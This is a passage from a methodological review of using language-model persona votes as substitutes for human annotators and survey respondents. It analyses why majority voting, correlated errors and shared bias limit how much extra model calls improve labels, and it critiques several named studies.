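Average accuracy can never exceed two thirds, because the vote ends up wrong on the 0.4 items. It also doesn't rise steadily. The first few calls mostly help the 0.8 items, which have little left to gain after nine. Between 9 and 45 calls, the 0.4 items lose more than the 0.55 items gain, because 0.4 is further from one half. After that, the slow gains on the 0.55 items outweigh the losses on the 0.4 items. A researcher who compared only 9 calls with 45 would conclude that extra calls reduce accuracy, even though accuracy is higher at 1,001 calls than at 9.

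Without the 0.55 items, accuracy can rise and then keep falling as calls are added. Suppose each call has a 0.85 probability of being correct on 60% of items and a 0.4 probability on the other 40%. Accuracy is 67% with one call, peaks at 71% with five, and then declines towards 60%, which is lower than with a single call.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern in real data in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* They had GPT-3.5 answer multiple-choice questions repeatedly and took the most common answer. On one dataset, AVERITEC, which has 500 claims to fact-check with four possible verdicts each, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. Split by difficulty, accuracy rose on the easy claims and fell on the hard ones. For one easy claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time. For one hard claim, it gave the right verdict 34%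 of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so more votes made the wrong verdict nearly certain to win.

They also derived that, for a dataset with two kinds of item and two labels, accuracy rises and then falls if single-call accuracy is further from 50% on the easy items than on the hard ones and there are enough easy items for the first extra calls to raise overall accuracy. (The printed theorem reverses the condition on the share of easy items, so it would wrongly predict a steady rise in the example above, where accuracy peaks at 71% and ends at 60%.) Chen, Davis and colleagues could predict the best number of calls from a small sample, but the items in it must have known answers. That number is also a compromise for the whole dataset, because the hard items would do best with a single call.

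Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 answers raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because accuracy on a few questions increased greatly, by up to 70 percentage points.

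Hard items are common on easier tests as well. Li and Long took nine answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A wrong answer received more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems with GPT-4.1-mini and on 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. Some of these errors may be due to the limit on answer length, which can cut off a long solution before it reaches a result. On 6.6% of the problems, each model gave the right answer at least once, but a wrong answer won the vote.

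Unlike the experiments above, *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) used personas, although these were roles such as a taxi driver or a literary critic rather than demographic profiles. Each of 31 personas judged which of two stories was more similar to a third. On 200 development items, the average single persona was right 69.1% of the time with Qwen3 and 71.9% with Gemma 3. The accuracy of the majority vote levelled off at just over 74% with both models as more personas voted.

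Fifteen or more of the 31 personas were right on only about 75% of items. On the rest, most personas chose the wrong story. At least one persona was right on more than 97% of items, but this is weak evidence that the vote wastes a lot of knowledge, because there were only two options and 31 coin tosses would practically always include at least one right answer.

Voting still has some value because single labels contain random error. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared several models with three human coders. Taking the majority label across models raised agreement with individual coders by 0.07 on average (Krippendorff's alpha), and taking it across coders raised agreement with individual models by 0.08. But once voting has removed the random error, a thousand more votes add almost nothing. This fits da Silva and colleagues' finding that five calls without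 a persona agreed with people at least as well as about 1,194 persona votes.

### Views that the mode discards

The modal vote can also remove the differences that personas were meant to supply. Suppose 6 of 24 personas each have a 0.9 probability of labelling a comment offensive, and the other 18 each have a 0.3 probability. As calls are added, the share of "offensive" votes approaches (6 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.3)/24 = 45%, so the final label is "not offensive". Without the six, the share would approach 30% and the label would be the same. The label would also be the same if all 24 personas had a 0.45 probability of voting "offensive", even though they wouldn't differ from one another.

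More calls make this loss more certain. With one call per persona, "offensive" wins outright by chance about 20% of the time and ties another 16%. With ten calls each, it wins about 3% of the time, and with 100 each, practically never. The label would change only if the easily offended personas made up more than a third of the population.

Taking the most common answer also distorts totals across a dataset. If 45% of the votes on each of 1,000 comments are for "offensive" and 55% are against, the modal labels mark none of the comments as offensive. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) makes this point about human ratings. It cites earlier work noting that majority voting moves the estimated average further from the population's true average because it doesn't discard ratings at random. It also cites evidence that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white annotators.

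Outvoted annotators are often not mistaken. In one sentiment dataset, *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found a large subset of annotators who agreed little with the aggregated labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted models to the labels of different demographic groups. For most groups, it found consistent rules that picked out material the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe, which suggests that the disagreement was not just random error.

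*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the border between hateful and offensive, for which annotators had highlighted the words that justified their label. For 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words, so they evidently noticed the same evidence but applied different thresholds for hatefulness. Treating the less common label as an error would misdescribe their disagreement.

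### Mode, median and mean

On an ordered scale, the mode doesn't depend on how far apart the answers are. Suppose 40% of votes on a text's sentiment are negative, 25% are neutral and 35% are positive. The mode is negative, but the median, the middle vote when sorted, is neutral. If negative counts as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as 1, the mean is −0.05.

Each is the best single answer by a different standard:

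| Answer | Votes that differ from it | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (mode) | 60% | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| Neutral (median) | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −0.05 (mean) | 100% | 0.76 | 0.7475 |

The mode matches the most votes but is far from many of the others. It can also jump from one end of the scale to the other. If 3% of voters switch from negative to positive, the mode becomes positive, while the median stays neutral and the mean moves only from −0.05 to 0.01. Finer labels can also change the mode. If the negative votes were split into 22% "negative" and 18% "very negative", positive would have the most votes without anyone changing their opinion of the text, and the median would still be neutral.

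When models grade the quality of texts, the mean of their scores usually matches human judgements better than the mode. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) had GPT-4o score each text five times from 1 to 5. The correlation with human scores was 0.666 for the mean, 0.648 for the median and 0.647 for the majority vote, compared with 0.635 for a single call at temperature zero. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used the model's probabilities for each score directly to predict which of two texts people preferred. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. An important reason is that the mode often gave both texts the same score, as it did for 35% of pairs with Llama-3.1-8B on a nine-point scale.

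These results should carry over to annotation tasks where the order of the items matters, such as finding the most toxic comments. But the mean assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, and it can hide that a group is divided, as it did with the ten women over sixty.

### When personas can change the modal label

Adding personas changes the modal label only if it changes which label has the highest average probability. If the model without a persona labels an item "offensive" with probability 0.45, the personas have to raise that probability by more than 5 percentage points on average to change the modal label. If the probability starts at 0.1, they have to raise it by more than 40 points. Personas therefore mostly change the modal label on borderline items, unless they all shift the probability strongly in the same direction.

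The effects of balanced personas tend to cancel out. Suppose the model outputs "offensive" with probability 60%, and half the personas multiply the odds of that answer by 4 while the other half divide them by 4. The probabilities become 86% and 27%, which average 56%, so "offensive" is still the most common label. With two labels, equal and opposite changes in the odds can shrink a lead but never reverse it. Here the lead falls from 20 points to 13, so the vote takes about 2.4 times as many calls as it would without personas to settle on the same label.

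Changing the majority label does not necessarily make it more accurate. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that, as calls are added, varying the prompts improves a majority vote only where it makes the correct answer the most probable. Otherwise, spreading the answers out can't improve the vote, and it can make the vote less accurate if the correct answer is no longer the most probable. The wording of personas can also shift every answer in the same direction, in a way unrelated to the views of the people they describe.

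### When a single label is enough

Some tasks need only one label. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives the example of marking words as nouns or verbs, where even one annotator may be enough. Majority labels can also work for more contentious subjects when the case is clear. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) found that they captured annotators' opinions well for plainly sexist posts. A platform that applies a written policy must decide whether to remove each comment, so it needs a single answer even when the votes are close.

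The modal label is the right choice for such a decision only if all mistakes are equally bad. If a platform considers missing an offensive comment twice as harmful as removing an acceptable one, it should remove comments whose probability of being offensive is above one third. It would then remove the comment with 45% of the votes for "offensive", although that comment's modal label is "not offensive".

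This rule treats the share of votes as the probability that the comment is offensive, but the two can be very different. In Bahuguna's experiment, Llama's most common answer was right on only 28.6% of the questions where its votes agreed most. A platform would have to compare vote shares with human labels before setting a sensible threshold.

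## How shared errors limit the value of more votes

Making more model calls doesn't remove the error they share, and that error can be so large that a few human labels do better than any number of calls.

### Splitting the error of an average

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of women would call a comment toxic, and averages k estimates from a model. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, split the mean squared error of such an average, which is its expected squared distance from the true share, into three parts:

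mean squared error = bias² + r × V + (1 − r) × V / k

The bias is the average error of the estimates. V is the variance of a single estimate around the estimates' own average, and r is the correlation between two estimates' deviations from that average. The formula assumes that V is the same for every estimate and r is the same for every pair.

To derive it, write each estimate as the true share plus the bias plus a deviation that averages zero. Averaging k estimates leaves the bias as it was. The variance of the average deviation is the sum of k variances of V and k(k − 1) covariances of rV, divided by k²:

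[kV + k(k − 1)rV] / k² = rV + (1 − r)V / k

Only (1 − r)V / k shrinks as k grows.

In an invented example, the bias is 0.10, V is 0.04 and r is 0.5, so the error is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02/k. The researcher could instead ask randomly chosen women whether they find the comment toxic. If 70% of women would say yes, a single answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. These answers are independent and unbiased estimates of the group's share, so the average of k answers has an error of 0.21/k.

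| Number averaged | Error with model estimates | Error with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| 7 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.002 |

One model estimate is about as accurate here as four human labels (0.21/0.05 = 4.2). But adding model estimates can't bring the error below 0.030, the error of seven human labels, so eight human labels are more accurate than any number of model estimates. The typical miss, which is the square root of this error, is 22 percentage points for one model estimate, 18 for five, and 17 for infinitely many.

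Halving the bias would lower that floor from 0.030 to 0.0225, and halving the correlation would lower it to 0.020. Doing either would require changing the model, the prompt or the mix of models.

### One model estimate against several human labels

Amin and colleagues compared models with people on 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people rated each comment, and the share of each group that found it toxic or very toxic served as the true value. Other people and a range of models then estimated that share without seeing any ratings.

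For all three groups, a single estimate from each of three GPT models was more accurate than one person's estimate. People usually underestimated how many members of the group would object. For comments rated by women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels, partly because a label can only be yes or no. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's label is off by 30 or 70 percentage points, while a model can answer 65%. This is an advantage for a project that can afford only one or two human labels per comment.

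Averaging several answers from the same model reduced the error only slightly, because the answers hardly varied. Mixing models of similar size from different families modestly but consistently improved on single estimates from those models, although the best model alone often beat the mixture. Raising the temperature made little difference. The decomposition predicts these results when V is already small and most of the error is bias.

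Choosing another model or rewording the question had larger effects, because both changed the bias. Instruction tuning also changed the bias. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, it cut the variance of the estimates from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the size of the average bias from 0.009 to 0.098. Averaging repeated answers could therefore greatly improve the base model's estimates but hardly improve the tuned model's. With only one estimate from each, the tuned model was still more accurate.

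Letting a model reason before answering sometimes made the bias worse. Qwen3 32B, an Alibaba model, reasoned that the insult in one comment targeted men, then estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find the comment toxic. The actual share was 89%. Any further call that followed the same reasoning would repeat the mistake.

Amin and colleagues tested narrower groups on a dataset of chatbot conversations, each with more than 100 human safety ratings. For all 16 models, the error was larger for college-educated women than for college-educated people overall, and larger still for college-educated Black or Latino women. It also tended to be larger for less common groups, for example for Black raters than for White raters.

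Some of this increase could come from noisier human figures, because narrow groups contain few raters. Narrowing the group also doesn't always increase the error. Several models had a lower error for Generation Z men with at most a high-school education than for Generation Z as a whole.

A model can also get a low error by estimating how toxic people in general find each comment, even if it predicts differences between groups poorly. To check for this, Amin and colleagues compared estimated and actual gaps between groups, comment by comment. For the gap between men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 when people estimated the views of their own group, but less than 0.08 for three models that reasoned before answering. For the gap between women and men, the best models did about as well as people.

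In all these experiments, the models estimated a percentage for a whole group. A persona call produces only one member's label, so a researcher needs many labels to estimate the same share. The results therefore support asking a model about the group directly, but they provide little evidence about how well persona votes would do.

### The effective number of votes

When each call returns a label, researchers often express the cost of correlation as the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

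effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of votes from the sum of the votes' variances and covariances. If each vote is "yes" with probability p, the average of k independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. A correlation of r between votes multiplies that variance by 1 + (k − 1)r, so the average has the same variance as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. As k grows, this effective number approaches 1/r.

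| Correlation r | 9 votes | 24 votes | 1,200 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 19.7 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Kohli measured r, the correlation between two models' errors, for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets about inference between sentences, such as whether one follows from another. Each item had 100 human labels, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. On the main dataset, r averaged 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. On the other two datasets, they were worth 2.35 and 2.48.

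The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the main dataset's items, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%). Kohli also simulated models that kept their own error rates but made their mistakes independently, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The simulation accounted for difficulty by grouping items according to how much people disagreed about them. Some of the 22-point gap may still come from items that are hard for models for other reasons, but voting doesn't remove shared errors whether or not difficulty causes them.

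The models tended to make errors on the same items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, with the same error rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and wrong on fewer than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Weighting the models by their accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and simulated accuracy on any dataset.

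People also make overlapping errors, since an ambiguous sentence can mislead many readers in the same way. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the estimate for the nine models.

At a correlation of 0.39, even the roughly 1,200 persona votes in da Silva and colleagues' study would count as only about 2.6 independent votes. However, Kohli measured the correlation between different models given the same prompt. Kohli did not test persona prompts and notes that they could change the correlation. Personas of one model share all of its training, which could make their errors more alike, while differences in the persona text could make them less alike. A researcher using the formula must therefore measure r for the personas, model and items at hand.

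The effective number of votes also depends on what the votes are used to estimate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three tasks and found that they were still worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes when scored as right or wrong. For estimating an item's full label distribution, the 32 votes were as accurate as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human labels on the three tasks. Extrapolating to infinitely many similar models raised these figures to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

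Many model votes can easily be worth only a few human labels. Suppose people give three labels to an item in shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and all 32 models choose the most common label. The squared error of the models' distribution is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The distribution from m random human labels has an expected squared error of (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²)/m = 0.54/m. The 32 votes are therefore worth 0.54/0.26, or about two human labels, even though every model gave the label that a modal vote should return.

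### When models choose the same wrong label

An effective number based on right and wrong answers treats all wrong answers alike, but the result of a modal vote also depends on how the wrong answers are spread across the labels. Suppose 40% of the votes on an item with four possible labels are right. If the wrong votes divide evenly among the other three labels, each gets 20% and the right label wins. If they all go to one wrong label, that label wins with 60%.

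Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often make the same errors. In the published answers of 71 models to four-option questions, two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

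Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones will reduce errors, but the remaining errors will probably overlap more.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting does not identify which one.

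Voting among correlated models can still help. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) combined seven models with three prompts to check whether product descriptions on a shopping site supported details such as colour. The errors of the 21 combinations had an average correlation of 0.36, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The majority vote matched the reference label on 95.0% of items, and no single combination did better.

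This comparison favours the vote because the researchers accepted a label without human review whenever the majority agreed with the item's existing label. On those items, 89% of the total, the majority was right by definition and any model that disagreed counted as wrong. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 3%, so the advantage of voting may be real but smaller than it looks. A few effective votes are better than one when the voters are about equally good, but when one model is clearly better, as in the test of Colombian law, the others can outvote it.

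Scarinci and colleagues also compared two ways of getting three votes. Three models with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of items, while one model with three prompts was right on 89.9%. Changing the prompt, which is all a persona does, therefore helped somewhat less than changing the model.

### Independent calls with shared errors

Repeated calls to one model are roughly independent on a fixed comment but correlated across a dataset, because they tend to be right or wrong on the same comments. That correlation depends on how much the comments differ in difficulty.

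Suppose a model has a 95% chance of labelling each comment correctly in one half of a dataset and a 25% chance in the other half. A single call is right 60% of the time. Two calls on the same comment are both right (0.95² + 0.25²)/2 = 48.25% of the time, compared with 36% if calls were independent across the dataset. Dividing the excess of 0.1225 by the variance of a single call, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, gives a correlation of 0.51 between the two calls.

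The decomposition gives the same floor from either point of view. If a right label counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the error is the distance between the average of k calls and 1.

| | Bias² | r × V | (1 − r) × V / k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each comment separately, then averaged | 0.2825 | 0 | 0.1175/k |
| All comments together | 0.1600 | 0.1225 | 0.1175/k |

When each comment is analysed separately, the bias is 0.75 for hard comments and 0.05 for easy ones, and the calls are uncorrelated. Pooling the comments gives an average bias of 0.40, and the difference between hard and easy comments then appears as correlation between calls. With either method, more calls cannot bring the error below 0.2825. Combining the per-comment bias with the correlation for the whole dataset would therefore count the shared error twice.

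The effective number of votes measures only how noisy the average is, so it shouldn't be used to predict accuracy. In the example, at a correlation of 0.51, it rises from 1 towards 1.96 as calls accumulate, but the accuracy of the majority vote falls from 60% to 50% because the vote settles on the wrong label for every hard comment.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this correlation for repeated calls. Seven open-weight models each judged ten times, at a temperature of 0.7, whether an answer to a reasoning problem agreed with a reference answer. On a sample of 150 answers, about half of them correct, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. Ten calls were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent calls, and they estimate that no number of calls would have been equivalent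 to more than two. On a harder set of answers, the highest limit was 3.13.

Ignoring the correlation also makes results look too precise. Across all the tests, standard errors that treated the ten calls as independent were too small by a median factor of about 2.7. A researcher who counts 24,000 persona calls as 24,000 independent observations may also underestimate the standard error.

If personas had no effect, their votes would be as correlated as repeated calls with a single prompt. Upravitelev and colleagues measured how correlated errors were between role-based personas in their test of story similarity. The 18 practitioner personas, such as a literary critic or a psychologist, were wrong on 29% of items on average. Two of them would both be wrong on 8.4% of items if their errors were independent, and on 29% if their errors overlapped completely. They were both wrong on 16.4%, which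 gives a correlation of (16.4 − 8.4)/(29 − 8.4) = 0.39. Among 13 everyday characters, such as a taxi driver or a nurse, the correlation was 0.46.

By the formula, the 18 practitioners were worth about 2.4 independent votes and the 13 everyday characters about 2.0. The practitioners were slightly less accurate individually, but their majority vote did slightly better (76.0% against 75.3%) because their errors overlapped less. Many of their prompts named a specific way of reading a story, such as looking for power relations. Demographic personas include no such instruction, so their errors might overlap more. The study doesn't report correlations separately for its three models, so the correlation among any one model's personas is unknown.

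Selecting personas that work well together is hard. Upravitelev and colleagues searched for the best eight of their 31 personas and found a set that was right on 82.0% of the development items in cross-validation. On 400 new items, the set was right on 70.5%, practically the same as the 70.3% for all 31 personas together. The search had only 200 labelled items to work with, so it mostly picked personas that happened to suit those items.

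### Samples that repeat their errors

Repeating a simulated study can reveal random error but not shared error, which recurs in every run. In the invented example with a bias of 0.10, two averages of 100 model estimates would typically differ by about 2 percentage points, but each would miss the true share by about 17 points.

*Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research centre's blog, describes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr that measured repeatability and accuracy separately. The researchers ran a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, each with a new human sample. They also generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and compared 123 survey variables.

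Three ways of creating the synthetic respondents gave different average pass rates on tests of consistency between waves. Generating a whole batch from a single prompt gave 0.59, and building the respondents one after another gave 0.75. A two-stage method, which first created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for the human samples.

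Agreement with the human answers improved much less. Average alignment stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, including those with repeatable results. Results for demographics and broad preferences were the most repeatable, while opinions of products and relationships between variables varied more from wave to wave.

Matching results from three runs of the two-stage method are good evidence that a fourth run would match, but they are no evidence that people would answer the same way. Researchers need at least some human answers to check this, and they can also use those answers to correct the simulated ones.

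## Tests of persona populations against the same model without personas

The image study by da Silva and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a persona population improves on the model behind it. It compared the votes of 24 personas with five calls to the same model without a persona.

### The persona population

The study used 50 photographs from PerceptSent, a dataset of 5,000 urban scenes. Five people had rated each scene as negative, slightly negative, neutral, slightly positive or positive. Each persona's prompt listed its four attributes as tags, such as "Economic status: Low income", and each persona rated every photograph in 50 separate calls. Nearly all of the 60,000 calls succeeded, leaving about 1,194 ratings per photograph.

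The model was Qwen3-VL:8B, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model from Alibaba, run at a temperature of 0.1. It generated reasoning before returning a rating, up to five descriptive labels, a caption and a one-sentence justification in the persona's voice.

Repeated calls with the same persona and photograph mostly agreed. For each such pair, da Silva and colleagues calculated the modal ratio, the share of the 50 ratings that matched the most common one. Its mean was 0.871 and its median 0.980, so in a typical case 49 of 50 calls gave the same rating. In a quarter of cases, no more than 38 did.

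Da Silva and colleagues take the agreement among their 50 calls as evidence of stable behaviour, but the settings produce much of it. At a temperature of 0.1, a 60/40 split between two ratings becomes 98/2. They also fixed the random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. According to the documentation for Ollama, the program that ran the model, a fixed seed makes a model generate the same text whenever it gets the same prompt, so the 50 calls should have been identical. They attribute the remaining differences to rounding, which is plausible for a model that reasons before it answers.

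They also conclude that persona prompts stabilize the model's output. Showing this would require the modal ratio for calls without a persona, which they don't report.

### Small average differences

The choice of persona explained 0.78% of the variation in the ratings (rank-based epsilon squared of 0.0078). The table gives the average rating for each attribute, with negative counted as −2 and positive as +2.

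| Attribute | Average ratings |
|---|---|
| Income | low −0.32, high −0.04 |
| Personality | pragmatic −0.25, analytical −0.21, empathetic −0.08 |
| Politics | conservative −0.23, progressive −0.13 |
| Gender | −0.18 for both |

Income had the largest effect, a gap of 0.28 points. Switching 7% of the high-income personas' ratings from positive to negative would produce a gap of that size. Politics had a negligible effect, and gender had no measurable effect.

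The test for differences between personas gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁸, but it treated all 59,708 ratings as independent, even though each persona's 50 ratings of a photograph were nearly identical. The test statistic was 490, and it grows in proportion to the number of ratings. Counting each set of 50 ratings once would reduce it to about 10, below the average of 23 that chance alone would produce with independent ratings. The test also ignored that every persona rated the same photographs, and ignoring this makes real differences harder to detect. Comparing the personas photograph by photograph would avoid both problems.

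Pooling the photographs also hides any persona-by-item interaction. The published figures allow a rough split of the total variance, which is about 3.2. Variation between repeated calls with the same persona and photograph contributes 0.21, or about 7%, and differences between the personas' overall averages contribute less than 1%. The other 92% or so combines differences between photographs with differences in how personas react to particular photographs. The study doesn't separate the two, but Da Silva and colleagues have released their data, so another researcher could.

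The study compares the personas only with the overall human ratings, so even a large interaction wouldn't show that the personas represent the people they describe. For example, we couldn't conclude from it that people on low incomes see these scenes more negatively.

### Five calls against 1,194

For the no-persona control, the researchers replaced the persona with an instruction to act as an impartial annotator and called the model five times per photograph. They ran this control with and without reasoning, and the table shows the version with reasoning. In each condition, they took the most common rating as the label and compared it with the label that at least three of the five people had given. That many people agreed on only 45 photographs when there were three classes and 36 when there were five.

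| Task | Photographs | Macro F1, personas | Macro F1, no persona | Kappa, personas | Kappa, no persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative or not | 50 | 0.807 | 0.862 | 0.615 | 0.725 |
| Positive or not | 50 | 0.797 | 0.836 | 0.597 | 0.672 |
| Three classes | 45 | 0.588 | 0.665 | 0.448 | 0.507 |
| Five classes | 36 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.791 | 0.879 |

The five calls without a persona did better than the 1,194 persona calls on every task. Without reasoning, the control scored the same or slightly lower (0.862, 0.816, 0.665 and 0.425 for macro F1) but still did better than the personas.

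After 1,194 calls, the persona vote has practically reached its limit, so nearly all its remaining mistakes are shared errors. Five low-temperature calls without a persona are probably close to their own limit too. If so, the comparison is between the limits of two prompts, and the number of calls hardly matters. Da Silva and colleagues say a fully symmetric comparison would need many more calls without a persona, but those calls would probably change the label only on photographs where the model is nearly undecided.

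The calls seem to share a bias toward extreme ratings. Personas chose one of the two extreme ratings 77.8% of the time, compared with 35.3% for people. In the control without personas, the share fell to between 65% and 66%, so about 30 of the 42 excess percentage points come from the model or the task prompt. The control used "neutral" about as often as people did (23% to 25%, against 21%), but it used "slightly negative" and "slightly positive" only about 10% of the time combined, compared with 44% for people. On five classes, the persona vote therefore mostly replaced a slight rating with the extreme one next to it.

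### How strong the comparison is

The difference in scores comes from very few photographs. On the first task, the published F1 and kappa values are consistent with nine wrong labels for the persona vote and six for the control. On the second task, they are consistent with ten wrong labels for the persona vote, eight for the control with reasoning and nine for the control without it.

The researchers report no paired test, which would compare the methods using only the photographs that one labelled correctly and the other didn't. At best, the control corrected three of the persona vote's nine errors on the first task and added none. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would happen 25% of the time. Any other arrangement of the errors would be weaker evidence of a difference. The control's F1 of 0.862 is also well within the confidence interval for the persona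 vote's F1 on this task, 0.807 ± 0.12.

The gap on five classes could come from a few photographs, because macro F1 is sensitive to single photographs when classes are this small. If six of the 36 photographs are slightly negative and a method never uses that label, its F1 for the class is 0. If it instead labels three of the six correctly and makes no new mistakes, its F1 for the class becomes 0.67 and its macro F1 rises by at least 0.13, which is more than the whole gap of 0.124 between the persona vote and the control. The agreement across all four tasks adds little evidence, since the tasks group the same ratings of the same photographs in different ways.

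Besides omitting the persona, the control prompt told the model to judge each image "objectively, without any personal or demographic lens". That instruction could itself make extreme ratings less common, so some of the improvement might come from asking for impartiality. Deleting only the attributes from the persona prompt would have isolated their effect.

These objections don't change the practical conclusion that making about 240 times as many calls, spread over 24 personas, did not visibly improve the labels. The experiment is too small to show that personas made the labels worse or to rule out a benefit of a few percentage points. The model's underuse of the slight categories is well supported because it appears with and without personas and is far too large to be noise. The finding that the attributes had a small average effect also holds, at least for this model and these prompts.

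### Personas for individual survey participants

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* tested single persona responses instead of votes, on a much larger scale. Two models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, answered 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey for more than 2,300 real participants, giving over 70,000 participant-question pairs. For each pair, each model answered once with a description of the participant and once without, at temperature 0.3. The description covered up to eight attributes, including age, education, occupation, income and religion.

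| | Exact matches, no persona | Exact matches, persona | Partial credit, no persona | Partial credit, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% | 0.621 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% | 0.627 | 0.627 |

Random guessing would match 27.3% of answers and score 0.537 with partial credit. Both models beat it, but none of the differences between answers with and without a persona was statistically significant.

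Without a persona, the model gets the same prompt for every participant, so apart from sampling noise it gives the same answer for all of them. It is right about the participants who hold that view. A persona description should help by identifying those who don't. In this experiment, the descriptions corrected about as many answers as they made wrong.

According to the study's abstract, personas significantly degrade performance in many cases, but its subgroup results hardly support this. Across 46 groups, two models and two scores, six of the 184 comparisons are significant at the 10% level, fewer than the 18 or so that chance would produce if the comparisons were independent. Two of the six favour personas, and both concern the same four farm owners.

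The results for income are more suggestive. Personas raised exact matches for the roughly 500 low-income participants from 34.7% to 36.6% with Llama and from 36.9% to 38.5% with Qwen. For the much larger middle-income group, matches fell by 1.2 percentage points with Llama and rose by 0.5 with Qwen. None of these changes was significant, but personas would help most with people whom the model's default answer fits badly, so the pattern is worth testing with better models.

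Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six newer models on the same wave of the survey, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They compared whole sets of answers to 100 questions and measured how far each real participant was from the most similar simulated one. Their score is the distance that 95% of participants fell within, divided by the same figure for distances between real participants, so a second human sample would score about 1.

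The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple program scored 1.16 by drawing each answer at random, in proportion to how many people had chosen it, without accounting for any connection between one person's answers. Some larger models and some settings with more reasoning came close to this program or beat it. None beat a Gaussian copula, which also reproduces the correlations between questions and scored 1.04. These scores suggest that newer models with personas still miss many of the combinations of views that real people hold, but they don't isolate what the personas contributed.

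### Group estimates with equal numbers of calls

In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) used the same number of calls with and without a persona. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate how US demographic groups had answered the questions in five surveys. For each group and question, they made 30 calls, asked for the percentage choosing each option, and averaged the replies. The prompt contained either no context, only the country ("You are from USA"), or one attribute of the group ("You are Male").

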